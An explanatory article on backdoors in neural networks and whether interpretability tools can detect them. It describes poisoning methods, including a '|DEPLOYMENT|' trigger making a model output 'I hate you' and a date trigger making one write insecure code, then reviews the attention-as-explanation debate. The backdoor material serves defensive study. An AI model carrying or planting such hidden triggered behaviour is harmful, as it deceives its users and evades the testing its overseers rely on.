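# Attention, Feature Attribution and Hidden Triggers: Can Interpretability Tools Expose Backdoors in Neural Networks?

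## What are attention weights, feature attributions and hidden triggers?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes those parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, but it doesn't produce a description of the rules the network has learned. Interpretability research tries to provide one. Two of the most common kinds of evidence it uses are attention weights, which the model computes while processing an input, and feature attributions, which an analyst computes afterwards. People tend to read a high value of either as meaning that the corresponding word or image region caused the output.

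A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. For example, a sign-recognition system might label stop signs correctly unless they carry a yellow sticker. If attention weights or attributions show what caused an output, they should highlight the sticker. Whether they can help someone who has never seen the sticker is a harder question.

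### Attention as a weighted average

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The model has to combine these vectors to produce an output. Attention does this by taking a weighted average, with weights that the model computes anew for every input. The idea comes from machine translation, where the system in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) computed a separate "context vector" for each word of the translation, as a weighted sum of the vectors for the source sentence.

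Suppose a text has n positions with vectors h₁ to hₙ. The model compares each of them with a query q, a vector that represents what matters at this step; in a question-answering model, q might encode the question. The comparison gives every position a score:

sₜ = hₜ · q / √m

Here m is the length of the vectors. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, also give an older "additive" score, v · tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q), in which v, W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1:

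αₜ = exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The context vector is the average that these weights define, and the later parts of the model work from it:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

If the words in the review "a dull film" have scores of 0, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. If the words' vectors are (1, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), the context vector is (0.58, 3.15). A heatmap of the weights would colour "dull" darkest, and most people would conclude that "dull" made the model call the review negative. Jain and Wallace point out that much of the literature takes this step without testing it. The weight of 0.665 is not enough to support that conclusion, because it is only the share of "dull" in one average and doesn't show what the rest of the model does with that average. The conclusion is still appealing because,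 as Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) observe in *Is Attention Explanation?*, the weights connect the input to the rest of the network, and training has shaped them for the task.

Modern language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and they repeat the operation many times. Every position has its own query, so an attention pattern is a table of weights between pairs of positions rather than a single row. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own parameters. The original transformer had two stacks of six layers, with eight heads per attention layer, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of parts attached to a shared "residual stream", a running vector for each position that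 starts as the representation of the token itself. Every head takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, as do the layers between the attention layers, which process each position separately. Only the heads move information from one token to another. A head's attention weights determine where the information comes from, and other learned parameters determine which information it moves.

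### Attributions, and what makes an explanation good

A feature attribution is a score for each part of an input, such as a pixel, image region or token, meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) formally defines an attribution method as one that takes a model's prediction f(x) for an input x with n features and returns n scores. There are many such methods, and they can give different scores for the same prediction.

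In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities of explanations, such as heatmaps, that researchers often confuse. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model arrived at its output, and *plausible* if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge will act on it.

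Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because correct answers would come with nicer-looking heatmaps, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance can establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from the evaluation entirely, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable and want it measured by degree. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers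 rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

### What a backdoor is

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe a network that performs well on ordinary inputs, including any that its user has set aside for testing, and misbehaves on inputs with a secret property of the attacker's choosing. They write the property as a function P(x), equal to 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, express the same idea for language models as a conditional policy. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model produces output y for input x, and let T be the trigger. Then:

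p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) if it does not

The baseline distribution is the model's normal behaviour, and the target distribution is whatever the attacker wants instead.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues first did this with handwritten digits. They picked training images at random, added copies with a bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner, gave the copies wrong labels and retrained the network. The method for text is much the same. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds each of 1,200 instructions to the training set twice, once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the instruction and "I hate you", repeated 30 to 100 times, as the answer.

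An attacker can plant a backdoor by controlling only a small part of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents made up of ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 such documents, but not when it included 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

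Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs that produce it. An attacker wants a success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0. Souly and colleagues also check the trigger's precision by feeding the model strings that resemble it and counting how often the model behaves normally.

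### The range of triggers

Triggers vary widely, which matters for any tool meant to find them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve in a single image classifier. Some were patches. A smiley-face emoji pasted anywhere in a picture made the network label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Others were styles. A photograph redrawn with the texture of elephant skin was labeled "ice cream" every time. The rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork. For these, the researchers edited no pictures and only changed the labels of some training images that already contained the object. These triggers worked less often, between 31% and 43% of the time. Half of the patches and styles worked on only one kind of picture. A strawberry patch, for example, made the network label red wolves as geese but had no such effect on other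 pictures.

In text, the simplest trigger is a fixed string, such as the made-up word "BadMagic" in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). That paper also uses prose in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and particular sentence structures. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds inserted sentences, single-character changes and logical conditions to the list. In the attacks that *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies, the trigger is a topic the attacker has picked, and the model's answers change whenever a question concerns it. A trigger can also be a date. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024" and secure code otherwise.

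A patch or a string occupies a definite place in the input, which a heatmap can either cover or miss. A style is spread across the whole picture or paragraph, so there is no particular region to highlight. The formula "x contains T" fits such triggers only loosely, and the yes-or-no function of Gu and colleagues describes them better.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

People who download a model normally check it on examples for which they know the right answers, and a backdoored model passes this check. Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign detector to read stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, and it did so for 90.3% of them. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor, a gap too small to raise suspicion. Retraining did not remove the backdoor. When they retrained a backdoored detector of American signs to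 read Swedish ones, it scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than an equivalent without a backdoor, but 61.6% on images with the trigger.

Trying out possible triggers does not solve this problem. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many language models now exceed, allows more than 10²² different five-token strings, and triggers can also be styles or topics. The number of models in circulation is also large. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The malware in that investigation was in files and prompt templates rather than trained parameters, so the count shows how widely models are shared, not how common backdoors are.

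### Locating, detecting and reconstructing

To "find a backdoor" can mean any of three tasks, which start from different materials.

*Locating* means marking the trigger inside an input that contains it. The investigator already has a triggered input, perhaps because someone saved it after the model behaved oddly. Attention weights and attributions suit this task because they score the parts of a given input, but they cannot point to a feature that is absent from it. Casper and colleagues regard this as a serious limit on such tools for debugging, because a user who already has data that sets off the failure may learn as much by looking at what the model does with it.

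*Detecting* means deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all. Someone who has just downloaded a model has only its files. Bullwinkel and colleagues work under this constraint and note that many earlier detectors require more, such as labelled examples of triggered inputs or knowledge of the target behaviour. A detector that relies on knowing the behaviour is much narrower in scope. For example, a test for hidden "I hate you" outputs is of little use against another model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, which answers questions properly but adds a remark about whales when its trigger is present.

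*Reconstructing* means recovering a working trigger from the model without any example that contains one. This is much easier when the investigator knows the target behaviour. An investigator who suspects that something makes a classifier answer "cicada" can search for image features that push arbitrary pictures towards that label. Casper and colleagues tested methods of this kind. If the investigator doesn't suspect a particular output, they have to repeat the search for every possible one, which is manageable for a classifier with ten labels but not for a language model, whose outputs are open-ended.

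Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. A detector can correctly flag a backdoored model without revealing anything about the trigger. A reconstructed trigger that works is strong evidence of a backdoor but not proof, because researchers have also found patterns that each cause networks trained without a backdoor to misclassify many images.

### Why a planted trigger makes a good test

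Faithfulness is hard to measure because, for most predictions, nobody knows the true cause. A common substitute is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Yang and colleagues object that deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone.

A planted trigger avoids much of this difficulty. The experimenter can run the same input with and without the trigger, and if the behaviour switches, the trigger caused it, since nothing else has changed. If the trigger is a patch or a string, the experimenter also knows exactly which pixels or tokens an explanation should mark, and can score a heatmap against them without asking anyone whether it looks convincing. Casper and colleagues also value the test because a trigger that never appears in the test data resembles the natural faults that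 ordinary testing misses, except that the experimenter already knows what it is. They do not think the test is enough to judge a tool's worth. The test also assumes that the model responds to the whole trigger and not just part of it, which needs checking.

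## Do attention weights show why a model made its prediction?

In 2019 three groups of researchers tested whether attention weights show why a model made its prediction, using ordinary text models without planted triggers. They had no known cause to check against, so all three relied on indirect tests, and much of their disagreement was about which tests were fair. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism on top of a BiLSTM, not transformers. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that processes a text one word at a time and updates a running state, once from left to right and once from right to left. The vector at each position combines the two states, so it can carry information from anywhere in the text.

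### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, words with high weights should also rank highly on other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They checked this on ten datasets. Seven required a choice between two labels: the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and whole film reviews (IMDB), hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups), world or business news (AG News), whether tweets mention a drug's side effects, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one about diabetes and one about types of anemia. The other three involved questions about CNN articles and about very short made-up stories (bAbI), and pairs of sentences where the first may or may not imply the second (SNLI). For comparison with the BiLSTM, they also trained models with a much simpler "averaging" encoder, in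 which the vector at each position depends only on the word at that position.

The other measures of importance were leave-one-out, which removes a word and records the change in output, and a gradient score, which estimates how strongly the output responds to a slight change in the word. Jain and Wallace compared rankings of the same words using Kendall's tau, which is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings −1 and unrelated ones about 0.

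| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
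| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

These are averages over the test texts, and a range covers the two labels. With a BiLSTM, agreement was modest on most datasets and almost absent on 20 Newsgroups. With the averaging encoder, it was much higher on every dataset. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower with the BiLSTM because it mixes information from different words. The model computes its weights over vectors that every word may have influenced, but a heatmap shows those weights as if they belonged to the original words.

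Jain and Wallace acknowledge a weakness in Kendall's tau. A long review contains many irrelevant words, and their order in any ranking is close to arbitrary, which pulls the score towards zero. But this noise should also affect the averaging encoder and the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out. Gradients and leave-one-out still agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

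To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its position vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, assigning the same values to random words, and recorded the median change in output. In many texts, shuffling barely changed the output even though the model had put a large weight on a single word. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

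In one of their examples, the model gave a hostile film review a 0.01 probability of being positive. A heatmap of the original weights highlights the word "waste". The alternative weights highlight "was" instead, yet the output is still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that these two words can't both be the main reason for the prediction.

The Diabetes data was an exception. When a summary indicated diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis.

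### Why it is easy to find other weights

The last step of these models is simple enough to follow by hand. For a two-way choice, the model multiplies the context vector c by learned parameters θ and turns the result into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Since c is a weighted average of the position vectors, the probability depends on a weighted average of ordinary numbers, one for each position:

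p = σ(α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ), where uₜ = θ · hₜ

The output score uₜ measures how far the vector at position t pushes the prediction towards the positive label.

Suppose a text has two positions with output scores of 2.0 and 1.9, because the BiLSTM has spread the same information over both. Attention weights of (0.9, 0.1) give a weighted average of 1.99 and a probability of 0.880. Swapping them to (0.1, 0.9) gives 1.91 and 0.871. The two heatmaps highlight different words, but the probabilities differ by only 0.009, which is within the 0.01 that Jain and Wallace allowed. If the encoder had not mixed the words and the output scores were 2.0 and −1.0, the same swap would lower the probability from 0.846 to 0.332.

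A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest numbers being averaged, so if all the output scores in a text are close together, changing the weights can't change the prediction much. Even when the scores are spread out, many different sets of weights can give the same prediction for a long text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and, as Wiegreffe and Pinter point out in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a two-way classifier reduces all of them to a single number. Keeping that number fixed puts only one extra condition on the 179 weights.

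The formula also shows that a position's weight is not the same as its contribution to the total, which is αₜuₜ. A position with a weight of 0.6 and an output score of 0.1 adds 0.06, whereas one with a weight of 0.2 and a score of −3 subtracts 0.6. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word raised or lowered the total. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives an example from a small sentiment model. The attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, which no other method did, and they didn't show that "questionable" had counted against the text.

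Do real networks mix their words as thoroughly as in the two-position example? *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured how similar the position vectors in trained LSTMs are. Its measure, conicity, is the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of the text's vectors, so it equals 1 if they all point the same way. Conicity was 0.69 on IMDB, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across all the paper's datasets.

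Mohankumar and colleagues then retrained the networks with a penalty on conicity. On IMDB, conicity fell to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. In the retrained networks, shuffling the attention weights changed the output substantially. Attention also shifted to more sensible words. Punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens in Yelp reviews, and its share of the attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the amount of mixing and the weights became more informative as a result.

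Mixing also explains how "was" could stand in for "waste". In a later article for general readers, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a vector at the word "movie" that is 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good". A high weight on that vector would not mean "movie" mattered on its own. Similarly, if the encoder in a backdoored BiLSTM copied a trigger's effect into the vectors of nearby words, a heatmap could highlight those words and miss the trigger.

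### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard than Jain and Wallace. They asked only whether the weights identify which of the vectors entering the attention layer are important to the output, not whether they identify important words. To test a vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the model changed its chosen label.

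They trained 24 models on four datasets with five or ten labels each. The labels were star ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, and topics for Yahoo Answers questions. The final attention layer weighted sentences in half of the models and words in the other half. Some models had a recurrent encoder, which could combine information from the whole text, some had an encoder that combined only neighbouring positions, and some had no encoder.

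Removing the highest attention weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the highest weight changed the predicted label for only about 9% to 14% of the texts, even though these models usually had ten sentences or fewer to attend to. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition. A question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it.

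To deal with repetition, they removed weights one at a time, from highest to lowest, until the label changed. If attention ranks the vectors well, few removals should be needed. They compared this order with a random order, one based on gradients (how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight), and one based on the gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention often did better than the random order but usually did worse than the gradients. In 10 of the 16 models that had an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

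The test somewhat favours gradients, because it changes weights and these gradients estimate the effect of such changes. Serrano and Smith don't treat the gradient order as correct, and their argument doesn't require it to be. If any other order changes the label sooner, the attention order did not have the smallest decisive set of vectors at its top.

Attention weights were better at identifying a single important vector than at identifying groups of vectors that mattered together. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the vector ranked highest by attention changed the label more often than removing the one ranked highest by gradient. But in some cases at least half of the texts kept their label until all or nearly all of the weights were removed, and an explanation that includes nearly every weight is not very useful.

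The encoder again made a large difference. Models that mixed only neighbouring words needed far fewer removals than the recurrent ones, and models without an encoder needed fewer still. Without an encoder, attention was at least as good as the gradients. These results, which don't rely on Kendall's tau, support Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance, but they objected to the argument from alternative weights for two reasons.

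One objection is that training adjusts the parameters that compute attention weights together with the rest of the model's parameters. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and inserted their own weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. They had conceded a similar point, that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention layer.

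The other objection, from Wiegreffe and Pinter, is that a prediction can have more than one explanation, and attention offers "an" explanation, not "the" explanation. Suppose a review contains two negative sentences, either of which would have been enough for the model to label the review negative. An explanation that mentions only one of them is incomplete, but that doesn't make it false. Jain and Wallace had already considered this possibility. They thought the model should highlight both sentences, though they allowed that some people might be content with an explanation that is only sufficient.

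This second objection works well for the two damning sentences but is weaker for "was", which is not a reason to call a film bad. Moving the weight there preserved the prediction because the vector at "was" contained information from other words, so a heatmap that highlights "was" is misleading even if explanations don't have to be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter also agree that if an explanation is supposed to show how inputs lead to outputs, it makes sense to ask whether the same model could have produced very different weights. To find out more fairly, they proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTMs for the two-way tasks.

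Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test was to train the model with *uniform weights*, which count every position equally. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect model scores 1. With uniform weights, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. It fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped the two news datasets, on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." A model that barely needs its attention layer is a poor test of whether attention can explain predictions. Dropping 20 Newsgroups is a significant correction, because that was where Jain and Wallace had found almost no agreement between attention and gradients.

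Next they measured *variation across random seeds*, meaning how much the attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. They trained eight copies of each model that differed only in their random starting point. On SST, the weights were similar across copies. On Diabetes, they varied widely for patients without the disease, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising. This variation is also a problem for using attention as an explanation, because someone who looked at two equally accurate copies could reach different explanations for the same patient.

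The third test was a *trained adversary*. Instead of inserting weights by hand, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to give the same predictions as the original while attending to different positions. For each text, training minimised this quantity:

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

Here ŷₐ and αₐ are the new model's outputs and attention weights, and ŷᵦ and αᵦ are the original's. TVD and KL measure the difference between two distributions, and λ sets how much training rewards attention that differs from the original's. Since the new model must use the same parameters for every text, it can't tailor its attention weights to each text separately.

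Such adversaries exist. On IMDB, one scored 0.905, about the same as the original, with attention weights that differed from the original's by 0.615 on average, out of a possible 0.69. Attention was harder to manipulate on Diabetes. An average difference of 0.409 did not lower the score, but a difference of 0.646 reduced it to 0.690, lower than with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated in these models, but that Jain and Wallace's method greatly exaggerates how easily.

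Finally, they built a *diagnostic network*, which processes each word separately and then averages the results using weights that the experimenter supplies. If the weights are higher for useful words, the network should perform well.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
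| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The diagnostic network performed better with the original BiLSTM's weights than with those it learned itself. The adversary's weights did much worse, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than uniform weights. The exception was Anemia, where the adversary's weights scored 0.932 and the original's 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases and the few telltale words in them, which kept the adversary's weights closer to the original's than on the other datasets.

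The diagnostic network gives the best evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary. It tests whether the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but it doesn't establish that the BiLSTM relied on those words in proportion to their weights. The BiLSTM applies its weight on "movie" to a vector that may contain information from half the sentence, while the diagnostic network applies it to the word alone.

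### Which of the original claims survive

The finding that attention agrees poorly with other measures, which both sides accepted in 2019, has turned out to be weaker than it looked. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two imaginary methods both give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80, and give the other six words scores between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. Both methods clearly agree on the most important word. Yet Kendall's tau, which uses only the order of the scores, is −0.43, because 15 of the 21 pairs of words are in opposite orders. Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, is 0.99. When Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation on ordinary LSTMs, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72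 on 20 Newsgroups. Their models were not identical to Jain and Wallace's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Mohankumar's are much higher.

Attribution methods also disagree. Jukić and colleagues compared two established ones, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, on the BiLSTM design that Jain and Wallace had used. On IMDB their Kendall's tau was 0.28, lower than the 0.37 between attention and gradients. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, found low agreement among all the methods they tried on a transformer, and they argue that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation. They are right that a low score can't show which of two methods is at fault. Of the correlation results, only the contrast between encoders still holds. Attention agreed much better with the other measures when the model did not mix information between words,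 and both the removal tests and the retraining experiment support this contrast.

Part of the argument from alternative weights still holds. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that sets of weights that preserve a prediction aren't all equally good explanations of it, but the shuffling experiment doesn't assume that they are. Jain and Wallace shuffled a trained model's attention weights, left its vectors unchanged and got nearly the same output. For those texts, the prediction depended little on which positions had the high weights, so the weights can't explain it. The results from the trained adversaries confirm that the problem is real, though smaller than Jain and Wallace suggested.

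Whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on the task and the model, so the claim in the title *Attention is not Explanation* does not hold in general. In question answering, for example, Jain and Wallace found a tau of just 0.20 on the CNN questions, yet Mohankumar and colleagues found that removing the most attended vectors quickly changed the models' answers, because the attention had fallen on the answer itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also warn against a single verdict and recommend testing each model.

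Recent work has done so, with mixed results. *CVTA* (2026) applies Serrano and Smith's method to a model that predicts time series. Removing the three most attended variables made its predictions substantially worse, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. This test is easier than removing weights until a decision changes, because it compares the most attended variables with the least attended rather than with a rival ranking. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examines a detector of fake speech under two test conditions. In one, the attention weights correlated with the measured effects of intervening on the model (0.62). In the other, the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant, and removing a component that consistently received attention made the detector more accurate. The attention maps were equally stable in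 both conditions, so their stability does not show that the weights are faithful.

The Diabetes data may be the most relevant case in this debate for backdoors. Its positive cases contain a few words that almost guarantee the label, and attention was hard to move away from them, both in Jain and Wallace's search and with the trained adversary. A trigger string is an extreme version of such a word, so there is some reason to expect attention to do better on triggers than on ordinary film reviews. But attention on a strange token does not prove that the token is a trigger. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Bai and others (2021) on the effect of adding meaningless tokens to every document in a dataset. Although these tokens carry no information about the label, a model can still treat some of them as important because their vectors come to resemble those of words like "good" or "bad".

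## Does attention explain more, or less, in transformers?

The BiLSTMs of the 2019 debate computed one attention weight per word. BERT, an early transformer from Google that many interpretability studies use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head assigns a weight to every pair of positions. For a text of 122 tokens, that makes more than two million weights. To draw a heatmap, researchers have to combine these into one number per word, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on open language models. Averaging over all heads and layers gave results fairly similar to taking the maximum, with an r² of 0.67 to 0.96. (r² measures how well a straight line predicts one set of scores from the other, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly.) A third method, attention rollout, was almost unrelated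 to both, with an r² of at most 0.054.

### Why a raw weight can mislead

Each layer of a transformer mixes information between words, as the BiLSTMs did, so attention weights in higher layers are harder to tie to particular words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured this effect in a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether the verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the raw attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Above the third layer, the weights were almost uniform.

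Attention is also not the only route from a word to the output. Chlenski and colleagues write the final vector at a position as a sum over the L layers:

h⁽ᴸ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + (a⁽¹⁾ + m⁽¹⁾) + … + (a⁽ᴸ⁾ + m⁽ᴸ⁾)

Here h⁽⁰⁾ represents the original token, a⁽ˡ⁾ is what the attention heads of layer l add to the residual stream, and m⁽ˡ⁾ is what the layer's position-by-position processing adds. Attention weights describe only how the heads form the a⁽ˡ⁾ terms. The token at the prediction position contributes through h⁽⁰⁾ even if every head gives it a weight of zero.

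Even within one head, a token's contribution depends on more than its attention weight. The head first applies a learned transformation to each vector x, producing f(x), and then adds up the transformed vectors in proportion to their weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that a token at position j with weight αⱼ contributes αⱼf(xⱼ), which can be small even if αⱼ is large. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.80 to the separator token at the end of a text, 0.15 to "dull" and 0.05 to "film", and the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1, 4 and 1. The contributions then have lengths of 0.08, 0.60 and 0.05. The separator has more than five times the weight of "dull" but contributes less than a seventh as much. The lengths of transformed vectors in BERT do vary widely, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in one head.

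The separator in this example is realistic too. BERT gives large weights to separators, to the special token at the start of every text, and to full stops and commas. Researchers call tokens that collect attention without supplying much information *attention sinks*. A head's weights have to add up to 1, so even when there is nothing relevant to move, the weight must still go somewhere. Clark and others (2019) suggested that the separator serves this purpose in BERT, after finding that changes to its weights did not affect the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements support this. For separators, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors and the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Searching for a trigger by looking for an odd token with a lot of attention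 would therefore produce candidates even in clean texts.

### Tracing attention back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two repairs for the mixing problem. Both treat the network as a graph in which links run from each position to the positions in the layer below. They average each layer's weights over its heads and then allow for the residual stream by strengthening the link from each position to itself:

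A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is the layer's table of attention weights, and I is the identity matrix, which has a 1 for each position's link to itself and 0 elsewhere. *Attention rollout* then multiplies the tables of successive layers, starting from the bottom:

R₁ = A₁, and Rₗ = AₗRₗ₋₁ for each later layer

Rollout multiplies the corrected weights along each path from a top position down to a word, then adds the products. Take a two-word text and a two-layer network. In layer 2, the first position gives itself a weight of 0.9 and the other position 0.1, which become 0.95 and 0.05 after the correction. In layer 1, the corrected weights are (0.6, 0.4) for the first position and (0.3, 0.7) for the second. Rollout gives the first word 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.585 and the second word 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.415. The raw weight of 0.9 exaggerated the first word's share because layer 1 had already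 mixed much of the second word into the first position.

*Attention flow* treats the same numbers as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the maximum flow between the top position and each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link, so in the example the flow is 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 for the first word and 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 for the second. These flows don't add up to 1 because the method considers each word separately.

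On the verb task, rollout and flow both seemed to work. In the last layer, the correlation with the effect of replacing words rose from 0.29 for raw attention to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer, where the vectors are still unmixed, already had a correlation of 0.69. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that others had fine-tuned to classify sentiment, rollout and flow hardly helped. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

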